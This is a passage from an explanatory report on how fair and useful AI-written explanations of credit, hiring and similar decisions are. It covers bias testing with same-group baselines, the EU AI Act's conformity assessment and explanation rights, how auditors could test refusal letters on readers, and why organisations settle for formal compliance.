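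Random variation would also explain why the instructions had so little effect on style, since telling a model to treat everyone equally doesn't stop the length of its answers from varying between runs. The failure of the instructions is therefore weak evidence that the differences come from training.

Finally, nobody rated the explanations. It's unclear whether the extra 17 words helped the women or wasted their time, so even a reliable difference in length wouldn't show which group was worse off. Veldanda acknowledges the lack of human ratings and limits the claim to automatic measures.

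### Comparing with people of the same group

A better test uses a same-group baseline, which is the variation in explanations between people of the same group. Suppose a bank tries two letter-writing programs on 100 applications. Each program writes every letter several times, under different German and Turkish names. These are the invented results:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in length between a German and a Turkish name | 30 words | 30 words |
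| Average gap between two names from the same group | 29 words | 12 words |
| Letters for Turkish names, on average | 1 word shorter | 25 words shorter |

Both programs would fail a test that only checks whether the gap exceeds zero. But the baseline shows that program A's letters vary almost as much between two German names as between a German and a Turkish one, so there is no sign that the group matters. Program B's letters are fairly consistent within each group but much shorter for people with Turkish names. The bank should find out what those shorter letters leave out.

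The baseline needs several names per group, because a single name can affect the result. In one part of their study, Young and Matthews had models rate the pain of patients from eight groups and compared the ratings with those for White men. When the White man was called Greg Baker, one model rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 10. When he was called Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.010. Someone who tested only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against White men. Across 24 model configurations, changing the patient's identity altered an answer about as often as asking the same question again.

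Every name should also appear on every application. In one part of the experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), job applications received average ratings of 2.96 with Black names and 3.39 with White names. In the main part, which put every name on every application, both averages were 3.18.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied texts closer to explanations, using repeat runs with the same name as a baseline. Four models wrote about 929,000 summaries of made-up résumés under names associated with eight groups, with two runs for each name. Average length differed between groups by less than one token, and average tone hardly differed. Larger shifts occurred in the sentence assessing the candidate's fit for the job. In the three open models, these shifts were more common between groups than between two runs with the same name, while in GPT-4o-mini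 the two rates were close. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name caused a large shift, rerunning the model with the same name also caused one.

Nghiem and colleagues then had language models score the candidates. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the assessing sentence, no group did consistently better. But in 14% of cases the same résumé's scores differed by at least two points out of ten across the eight names, compared with 5.4% when the model read the résumé itself. Such a system gives some applicants worse assessments for no good reason, but a test for disparities between groups doesn't detect this because everyone has the same chance of being affected.

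A baseline can also hide a real disparity if the test measures only how often letters differ and not which group is worse off. Suppose a program mentions the right to complain in 60% of letters to German names and 50% of letters to Turkish names. Two letters to different groups then differ on this in 50% of cases, and two letters to the same group in 49% on average. The difference looks negligible, although Turkish applicants are told of this right less often. *Instability Floors* (2026) makes this point about medical decisions and warns that a rate within the baseline doesn't prove there is no effect. The bank should therefore compare the 60% with the 50% directly.

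### Mistakes that fall on some groups more than others

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* offers stronger evidence of real disparities. Five language models turned feature attributions into letters about refused credit, denied promotions, remedial classes and rejected law school applications, with 100 people for each type of decision. The researchers could compare each letter with the attribution behind it. For every letter, they also varied whether the person's protected characteristics were stated, left out or changed, and they corrected for the number of statistical tests.

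The clearest case comes from data on Saudi employees. One to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because more experience sounds better. It made this mistake for both men and women, but 53% of the women and only 26% of the men had one to five years of experience. As a result, the letters gave the direction of the most important factor correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. Changing the stated age in the letters barely affected a similar gap between younger and older employees. Leaving out protected characteristics can't remove this kind of disparity, because the model never relied on them.

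More accurate models largely avoided such mistakes. None of the study's 19 disparities in accuracy involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most expensive models. A small lender that uses a cheaper model may therefore send worse explanations to some groups without intending to.

The expensive models had a different problem. When the applicant's race was stated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no role. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the share to 10%, and leaving race out nearly eliminated the statement. The statement was true, but the letters were limited to 250 words, and those that included it covered fewer of the applicant's other characteristics.

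Every combination showed a significant disparity between groups except one, which used one of the two expensive models and left out the protected characteristics. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed, and no applicants read the letters. Still, the study shows that a bank should test the program that writes its letters separately from the model that makes its decisions.

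### Does the law require equal quality?

Veldanda presents explanation disparity as a possible compliance problem under Article 13 of the AI Act. But that article covers what a provider gives a deployer, not what an affected person receives. The phrase "meaningful information", which Veldanda attributes to recital 48 of the Act, comes from the GDPR. The relevant right is in Article 86 of the AI Act. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* points out that this article contains nothing about differences between groups.

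Article 86 sets a minimum for everyone. A deployer breaches it by sending a Muslim applicant a letter too vague to be "clear and meaningful", whatever it sent to Christians. But if both letters meet that standard and one is better, the applicant who got the worse letter needs another rule to challenge the difference.

Discrimination law is the obvious candidate for addressing unequal explanations. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. A letter that makes a refusal harder to contest could plausibly count as less favourable treatment, though no EU court appears to have decided this. Reassurances that depend on race might be direct discrimination, if a court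 thought the lost detail mattered. The mistakes about work experience fit indirect discrimination better. An employer would have to justify using the less accurate model, and saving money is a weak justification under EU law.

The directives, however, cover race and sex in both employment and services such as banking, but religion, age, disability and sexual orientation only in employment and training. A Muslim applicant who received a worse refusal letter from an employer than other applicants did could rely on EU rules about religion. If the letter came from a bank, the applicant would need national law or an argument that the bank had reacted to their ethnic origin. American credit law is broader. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's protected grounds include religion and age, and it bans discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", which seems wide enough to include the refusal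 letter.

Accessibility rules, by contrast, may require an organisation to change the text or its format for some people. Under Britain's Equality Act, businesses must make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, which can include providing information in an accessible format. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires information about consumer banking services to be no harder than level B2, the upper-intermediate level on Europe's scale for language learners. A bank could argue that a refusal letter isn't information about the service, but relying on that argument would be risky.

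The plain-language rule in Article 12 of the GDPR covers everyone and requires information to be intelligible and easily accessible. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on transparency, information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. A letter could therefore meet this standard even if most members of a small minority couldn't follow it. The guidelines do call for a translation when an organisation targets speakers of another language, so a bank that advertises in Turkish should be ready to explain its refusals in Turkish. In the United States, Regulation B allows but doesn't require lenders to send notices in other languages.

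These rules set a minimum standard of explanation for each person, ban some causes of inequality, and provide help for some readers for whom the standard letter would be inadequate. They don't create a general duty to give all groups equally good explanations.

### Different letters for different readers

A bank might object that equal letters are the wrong goal because readers need different things. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) provides evidence for this. In an experiment with over 160 online workers, people's prior views about algorithms and fairness affected how they reacted to different styles of explanation, and the paper suggests adapting explanations to the reader. An applicant who works in finance may want the full calculation, while someone with little time may prefer three sentences.

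This is a good objection to requiring the same text for everyone, but it doesn't justify letting a program use people's names to guess what they need. A person with a Turkish name may have a doctorate in German literature, and if the program gives them a simplified letter that omits the dates of the missed payments, they lose the facts they need most. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* suggests a useful distinction between differences that follow from a person's record, which can be legitimate, and differences that appear only because the program has seen a label for race or sex, which generally aren't. For example, a letter can legitimately mention a woman's good grades because her grades are good.

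A bank could meet different needs by letting every applicant choose between a short version, a detailed version and translations, all containing the same reasons, figures, dates and instructions for objecting. It would still have to check that the versions work, for example by testing whether readers find an error planted in the letter. Suppose 80% of native speakers and 50% of other readers find it in the original letter, and 82% and 72% find it after a rewrite. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, and both groups do better. The bank should look at each group's figure as well as the gap, because making the letter so vague that only 50% of each group found the error would also remove the gap. The bank can ask volunteers in such a test which group they belong to, but it often doesn't know this about its real applicants.

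## What can outside audits and conformity assessments establish?

A bank can run most of the tests described so far on its own letters, but applicants and regulators then have to trust the bank's account of the results. The natural remedy is for someone outside the bank to check. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to read a refusal letter.

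### What the provider checks

A conformity assessment covers the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which concern risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security. According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, providers use a procedure called internal control to assess most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, public benefits and credit scoring. This procedure does not involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

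Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks that the provider makes itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures for deciding who tests what and who signs it off, meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the system complies with Section 2. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to agree before the system goes on sale.

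Outside assessors have a larger role for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider may assess its own system, a procedure called internal control, only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (official European technical standards) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must hire a notified body. Most of the standards don't exist yet, so if the rules applied today, providers would generally need a notified body. Many could assess their own systems once the standards are ready.

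The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It has not yet done so. According to recital 43 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, biometrics is currently the only area of Annex III for which member states can designate notified bodies. A company that sells scoring software therefore can't get an official outside assessment, even if it wants one.

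Notified bodies also assess many AI systems in products such as medical devices, under the rules for those products. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body, mapped these procedures and found that several don't require an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. The Omnibus seems to close that gap by adding an assessment of the quality management system for such products in its new Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This does little for explanations, because the Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers only Annex III systems. Outside biometrics, most people with that right are affected by systems that no outsider has assessed.

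### Why the letters fall outside

Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, so a conformity assessment doesn't cover it. The closest requirement in Section 2 is Article 13, under which the provider's instructions must, where applicable, describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output. Suppose a software company sells the bank a scoring model with a function that lists each input's share of the score. The company's assessment should establish that the function works as documented and that the instructions explain how to read the list. The assessment stays valid even if the bank ignores the function and writes "Your score was below our minimum" to everyone.

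This may change if the company's product also writes the letters, because their text is then an output of the assessed system. Section 2 still sets no standard for how well an applicant must understand that text. If the bank instead adds a general-purpose language model to put the attribution into words, that model probably needs no conformity assessment, because it doesn't evaluate creditworthiness. Yet this is the step at which GPT-4o-mini wrongly described employees' work experience as a disadvantage.

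The assessment still has some value for an applicant. A bank can't explain a decision if its supplier's system kept no record of the inputs or provides no way to tell how they affected the score, and the assessment should reveal either problem.

### One standard out of many

The Act's requirements are broad, and providers look to harmonised standards for the detail. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

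The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025, then by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). By 21 October 2026, when the briefing was last updated, one standard had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the date it took legal effect.

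EN 18286 concerns a provider's procedures. A provider could have a written procedure for reviewing explanations before release, follow it, and still release explanations with labels like "FEAT_1_V.0.1" because the reviewer is an engineer who understands them.

A standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, was still in development in July 2026, as were drafts on bias and conformity assessment, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's government. No final version of the transparency standard appears to have come out by December. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended primarily for providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The finished standard will therefore probably contain little that applies to a bank's letters, unless the bank built its own model. The companion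 draft on human oversight is also some way from completion, since it was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The international bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability and a taxonomy of transparency in 2025. Providers can use both, but neither creates a presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act.

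### Where a measurement could enter

A provider can add measurements of explanation quality to its technical documentation, such as the share of refusals that become approvals when the stated reason changes. Few people would read them, because the documentation goes to authorities and notified bodies, not the public. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form, which the Omnibus requires notified bodies to accept. If the form has no field for such measurements, those companies are unlikely to volunteer them.

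Tools such as Veldanda's, which compare explanations across many artificial cases, are better used before sale, when the provider has access to the system and can fix the problems it finds. But the provider can test only the explanations its own software produces, before the bank has shortened them, translated them or passed them through another program.

A provider could first learn about real applicants through monitoring after sale. Article 72 requires a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Adding a field to that template for how many decisions deployers reversed after a complaint, and why, would be an easy improvement. The figures would depend on the deployers, though, and a provider with twenty banks as customers could easily receive figures based on twenty different ways of counting complaints.

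Somebody has to audit the deployer to learn about the letters themselves. The AI Act doesn't require this, but data protection authorities can carry out an audit under Article 58 of the GDPR, and a bank can commission one voluntarily.

### How an auditor could test the letters

An audit should start with a purpose and a measure that fits it, such as the planted-error test if the purpose is correcting wrong data. Before anyone sees results, the auditor and the bank should also agree in writing on a pass mark, for example that at least 70% find the error, at most 20% challenge a correct record, and no group does more than 10 percentage points worse than another. In the FCA's experiment, the plain list of data was best for spotting bad decisions and worst for naming the main factor, so an auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can pass almost any letter.

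The auditor, rather than the bank, should then draw a sample of real letters from a complete list of refusals. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and 1,000 of them are over 60, a random sample of 300 will include only about 30 older people, so drawing 150 from each age group is better. The auditor checks whether each letter went out on time and whether its facts match the original records. If none of the 150 letters to older applicants contains a wrong figure, the true share with errors could still be as high as 2% (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the sample size), or 20 of the 1,000. The Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for only six months, so an auditor who arrives a year later may have nothing to compare the letters with.

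The auditor needs matched test cases to find out what the bank would have written to the same applicant under another name, because real letters can't show this. Forty invented applications, each run three times under each of two German and two Turkish names, produce 480 letters. The two names per group and the repeat runs provide the same-group baseline. The auditor can also rerun these applications with the stated reason changed.

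The auditor next tests the letters on readers, because none of these checks involves anyone who has to understand the letters. The auditor recruits people who might apply for a loan and gives them the planted-error test, using letters that the bank's own system wrote. These should be ordinary letters from the matched cases, not examples the bank has polished for the audit.

### How many readers?

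Comparing groups takes more readers than most people would guess. Suppose 70% of one group and 60% of another understand the letter. The usual formula for the number of readers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). The shares give 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45. With unrounded values for the two constants, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353 readers per group and 706 in all. At an invented price of €5 per reader, this would cost around €3,500.

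A gap of 70% against 50% would need only about 90 readers per group, while 70% against 65% would need nearly 1,400. If one group is hard to recruit, extra readers from the other can only partly make up for the shortage. Even with unlimited readers from the group at 70%, the auditor would need about 188 from the group at 60%. The formula also assumes that each reader counts once, since five answers from one person provide less information than answers from five people.

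Small audits can be falsely reassuring. With 100 readers per group, an auditor has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 10-point gap. If the audit misses it, the report will probably conclude that there was "no significant difference", which a bank could quote in good faith. Reporting the range as well would be more honest. If the two groups scored exactly 70% and 60%, the range would run from 3 points in the second group's favour to 23 points against it.

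### What different kinds of access allow

How much of this an auditor can do depends on their access. With black-box access, they can send inputs to a system and read its outputs, but cannot inspect its inner workings. They may also see the bank's records, or get access to the model, the code and the people who run them.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
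| Black-box | Whether the stated reason changes the decision; whether letters differ between matched cases; whether readers understand the test letters | Which letters real applicants received, and whether the data behind them were correct |
| Records | Whether real letters went out and matched the files; how many complaints succeeded | What would have happened if a fact had been different |
| Inside | The exact calculation; which reference group determines the main reason; influences nobody thought to test | Whether anyone outside the bank understands the letter |

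Even with the full source code, an auditor would need to test the letters on readers to find out whether they work. Black-box access combined with records is probably the most useful. Black-box tests can show that the program writes good letters, and records can show that the bank used the same program for its customers. Inside access adds most when a letter names a main reason, because that reason can depend on the choice of reference group, which may be a single line in a configuration file that is hard to infer from outputs. It adds less for a language model, because nobody can read its billions of parameters as reasons. With any kind of access, an organisation can still deliberately mislead the auditor.

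Public authorities can demand more information than a private auditor, whose access depends on its contract with the bank. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can demand documentation and training data, and the source code if other tests prove insufficient. For banks, the market surveillance authority is normally the financial supervisor.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

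To compare groups among real applicants, the auditor has to know who belongs to which group. Banks usually know an applicant's age and often their sex. They rarely know ethnicity, religion or health, which are among the special categories of data that the GDPR generally prohibits using.

The Omnibus made an exception in the new Article 4a of the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other systems if the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of these conditions apply:

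- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
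- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a permits but does not require checks for bias, as its second paragraph expressly states for deployers. A bank can therefore choose not to check whether its letters serve Muslims worse. It is also a little uncertain whether unequal explanations count as bias under the article. For providers, the permission refers to bias in training and test data, which does not describe unequal explanations well. For deployers, a letter that makes it harder for one group to contest a decision plausibly harms fundamental rights, but no court appears to have considered this.

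The first condition affects the order of an audit. Matched test cases are synthetic data, so a bank that hasn't tried them will find it hard to argue that it needs its customers' religion. The ban on access by other parties is harder to satisfy, because an outside auditor very likely counts as another party. One could argue that an auditor who works under the bank's instructions is part of its own operation, but that auditor would have little independence. A safer arrangement is for the auditor to write the analysis program and for the bank's staff to run it and hand over only the totals, although the auditor then has to trust that they ran it on the right data.

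Reader tests largely avoid the problem, because volunteers can consent explicitly to the use of such data, which the GDPR allows without Article 4a.

### What the report should contain

Regulators often see only the audit report, and a bare percentage in it can be misleading. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine things that an audit should disclose when it compares ways of making a model's decisions fairer. The last column of the table adapts them to an audit of letters.

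| Field | What the report should state | In an audit of letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method the audit could have recommended | Every version of the letter tested |
| 2. Rule | How the audit chose between them, with tolerances and tie-breaker | The measure and the pass mark agreed beforehand |
| 3. Duplicates | Candidates that make identical predictions | Versions that differ only in name |
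| 4. Rerun baseline | How much the result changes when the auditor repeats the audit | Variation between repeat runs and within groups |
| 5. Availability | How many people's groups are known | The same, for readers and recipients |
| 6. Pattern of missing data | Whether data are missing at random or more often for some groups | Who declined to state their group |
| 7. Combined groups | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex | Comprehension among, say, older women |
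| 8. Worst-served group | Its accuracy, beside the average | Its comprehension, beside the average |
| 9. Identity of that group | Which group it is, and how often that changes between runs | The same, across repeated reader tests |

Tomar tested the need for these fields on American census survey data, with models that predicted things like income and employment. An automated audit compared an ordinary model with four ways of making it fairer and recommended one of the five. When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods and reran the audit, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. When Tomar kept all the labels and repeated the audit with different random choices, it changed in 53.8% of cases. The repeats also drew different samples of people, so the second figure reflects the variability of the whole audit, not only of the algorithms. Even so, the 37.3% alone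 is little evidence that missing labels changed the recommendations.

Without group labels, the figure rose to 60.2%, but much of that increase came from counting identical candidates as different. Two of the methods need group labels to have any effect, so without them they produced exactly the same predictions as the ordinary model. Counting the identical candidates once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

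Field 8 matters for a different reason. A method that equalised error rates between groups lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both across the population and for the worst-served group. If a report had given only the reduced gap between groups, the method would have looked successful.

The experiment has an important limit for audits of real people, because Tomar hid the labels from the methods but used them to measure the results. A real auditor who lacks the labels can't use them for either purpose. Suppose 70% of majority recipients understand a letter, as do 70% of minority recipients who state their group, but only 40% of minority recipients who don't state it. If half of the minority recipients state their group, the true figure for the minority is 55%, but the auditor sees 70% and reports no gap.

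Guessing people's groups from their names or postcodes doesn't solve this. If a fifth of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other, a true gap of 15 points will appear as 9, assuming the wrong guesses are unrelated to understanding. A guess about someone's ethnicity may also count as sensitive data.

Tomar considers the standard little burden because it requires no demographic data beyond what an institution already holds, and notes that New York's hiring audits must already report combined groups and the number of people whose group is unknown. Nobody has yet tested whether regulators read reports better when they include all nine fields. For letters, the rerun baseline and the worst-served group's result seem the most valuable of the nine, and a report with room for only two should include those.

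### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them and pays for the work. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a public body in each country checks that assessors are competent and impartial. This probably keeps out the worst assessors, but a strict assessor can still lose a customer to a lenient one.

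The best evidence on outside audits comes from pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen set of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other teams recheck some of the readings. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and their factories then polluted less.

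Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show which of them mattered most. Auditing letters also differs from auditing chimneys, where a second team can measure the same smoke. Measured comprehension depends on which question the auditor asks, so a friendly auditor can help the client without falsifying anything. That makes it more important for someone other than the bank to choose the auditor, and for the measure to be fixed in advance.

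The AI Act already contains two other arrangements. When police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. For some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider pays for the assessment but doesn't choose the assessor, much as in Gujarat. This arrangement would be a good model for audits of deployers. The bank would object that it has to let in an auditor it didn't pick and might not trust with its formula. Letting the bank reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest, but not propose the replacement, would meet most of that concern.

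### When the certificate replaces the explanation

Suppose an applicant refused credit complains that the bank's letter makes no sense, and the bank replies that an independent body has certified its AI. The certificate is more likely to be for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, for which private firms offer certification. For credit scoring, it can't be a certificate from a notified body under the AI Act. The certificate may be genuine, but it covers the bank's management procedures, and the applicant still doesn't know which missed payment is wrong.

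A certificate itself becomes formal compliance when people accept it in place of what it was meant to show. This could happen without bad faith. A bank buying scoring software may ask suppliers for a certificate because its purchasing staff can't judge an explanation, and a busy regulator may look first at banks that have none. Legally, a bank should not be able to rely on such a certificate against an applicant. Even a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers, and EN 18286 covers neither Article 15 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act.

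Certificates also go out of date. Article 43 requires a provider to repeat its conformity assessment after a substantial modification to the system, but changing the wording of the bank's letters doesn't modify the scoring system. A bank could pass an audit with the long letter in March, replace it with the one-sentence letter in April, and keep displaying the auditor's seal.

A certificate for the letters would need to be much narrower than the usual kind. It could state that in March 2027, 72% of 353 readers in one group and 68% of 353 in another found a false entry in version 4 of the bank's refusal letter. It could also state that the certificate lapses when the bank changes the letter or the model. A seal would be more convenient for a purchasing department, but an applicant's lawyer could compare this certificate with the letter the client received.

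## Why do organisations settle for formal compliance, and what changes that?

A bank that responds to a confused applicant with a certificate may sincerely believe it has obeyed the law. Sociologists and lawyers have studied for decades how organisations come to believe this, mostly in employment, accounting and privacy. None of their main theories is about duties to explain decisions, so applying them to refusal letters requires reasoning by analogy.

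### When courts accept the symbol

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Edelman called these symbolic structures, because they signal attention to the law whether or not they work. She argued that lawyers and judges gradually came to see having these structures as compliance, so employers helped shape what the law required of them.

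Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly showed "deference", meaning that they treated a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without checking whether it was adequate. In a later case, from 2000, an employer's harassment policy required staff to complain to their immediate supervisor, who here was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

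*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examines who won in the same sample of cases. Employees won at least something in 43% of them. The estimates imply that an employee's chance of winning would fall from 43% to about 20% if the judge deferred to one structure without examining it, and to about 19% if the judge examined it and found it adequate. Deference to an unexamined structure therefore helped employers almost as much as a finding that the structure was adequate.

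This is a correlation, and a judge may decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards. But the link was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees slightly more. It also held when employers asked to win without a trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. So the whole link can't easily be explained by judges deliberately citing policies to justify decisions they had already made.

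Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the person suing had little power and the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as a motive. Both conditions fit a refused borrower and a scoring model quite well. Yet in the Austrian case behind C-203/22, the judges looked at what the credit agency had told the woman it had scored, perhaps because a letter is easier to inspect than a motive.

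### Creative compliance and paper audits

The British sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet studied companies that followed precise rules to the letter in order to defeat their purpose, a practice she called creative compliance. Under British law in the 1980s, a parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in its group accounts. A company was a subsidiary, roughly, if the parent held more than half of its equity or controlled its board. Businesses set up companies that fell just short of this test and kept large debts out of their group accounts. In much the same way, the letter telling our applicant that sixteen years in the same job would have got them the loan follows the wording of the duty to explain but defeats its purpose.

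Edelman attributes formal compliance to vague law and McBarnet attributes it to precise law. Both can be right, because an organisation can meet a vague duty with a policy of its own choosing and a precise one in the least useful way. McBarnet's evidence comes from case studies and interviews, so it shows how organisations comply formally with precise rules, but not how often.

Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). When auditors can't easily check the work itself, they check the organisation's system for monitoring it, and the organisation gets better at producing records. Power drew on British audits of companies, hospitals and universities, but he interprets them more than he tests his argument.

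Waldman (2020) gives an example in *Privacy Law's False Promise*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, ordered Google to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. The first report said, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. Waldman read a redacted version, so the assessor may have done more than he could see. A privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) disagreed that such assessments don't work, calling that "a false conclusion".

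Waldman also interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and applied Edelman's theory to what they told him. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Lawyers told him they knew the GDPR is about risks to individuals, but said many companies' programmes drift towards focusing on risks to the company. One said that a company is naturally interested in "keeping itself out of the papers, and of course out of court".

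These interviews show how formal compliance can feel to the people involved, but not how widespread it is. Waldman spoke to a small number of people, some of whom he met at conferences, and he acknowledges that many companies take privacy seriously. He also didn't ask about refusal letters. The table gives a plausible prediction from each theory and a test that nobody appears to have carried out.

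| Theory | Prediction for explanation duties | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman: symbolic structures | Courts and regulators accept an approved template or an appeals desk as proof of good explanations | Whether judges read a letter less closely when the bank has such a template |
| McBarnet: creative compliance | Banks meet each listed requirement in the least informative way | Whether letters become less useful after a rule becomes more precise |
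| Power: audits of paperwork | Auditors check the procedure for writing letters, and banks improve the procedure | Whether readers find more errors in letters from audited banks |
| Waldman: risk to the company | Staff choose the wording least likely to cause a lawsuit | Whether letters become vaguer when lawyers have to approve them |

### Causes that need no bad faith

In an interview with TeachPrivacy, Waldman said that few people in companies are plotting against privacy. He argues instead that companies redirect the efforts of well-meaning staff.

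A bank employee who has to supply the "main elements" of a decision under Article 86 of the AI Act can't look up what that means, so it is sensible to ask what other banks do. Waldman describes privacy professionals sharing checklists and templates at conferences. This saves work and spreads good ideas, but poor templates spread just as easily. Once every bank uses a poor template, a bank that writes something better has to explain to its own lawyers why it is taking the risk of departing from it.

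That risk is real, because a specific letter gives the applicant evidence. If a bank writes that one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision, and one of the recorded missed payments turns out to be false, the letter shows that the bank refused the loan because of that error. A vague letter provides no such evidence, and the lawyer who approves it will probably never hear from the people who couldn't use it. The lawyer will certainly hear about a precise letter that ends up in court.

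Trade secrets are another reason organisations settle for formal compliance. Under C-203/22, companies can protect them by handing the information to an authority or a judge, but leaving out the detail is much less work. Cost also matters, because the department that writes the letters pays to improve them, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the bank.

Loredan notes that users, engineers, company officers and regulators need different amounts of detail. A bank that writes only one explanation is likely to write it for the regulator, who can fine the bank. This may be why a borrower receives fourteen pages of model documentation.

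### When the supplier has the evidence

Even a bank that wants to explain a decision may lack the necessary records. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe automated decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different companies. Businesses commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing. Suppliers also update their models, so a system may behave differently from how it did in testing.

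Suppose the bank buys its scores from a supplier and refuses our applicant in March. In April the supplier changes the model, which now subtracts 20 points instead of 30 for each missed payment and 7 instead of 5 for each €1,000 of card debt. The applicant asks for an explanation in May. The bank has kept only the inputs and the score, so it runs the application again. The new model gives the same score, 580, so the bank sees no sign of a problem.

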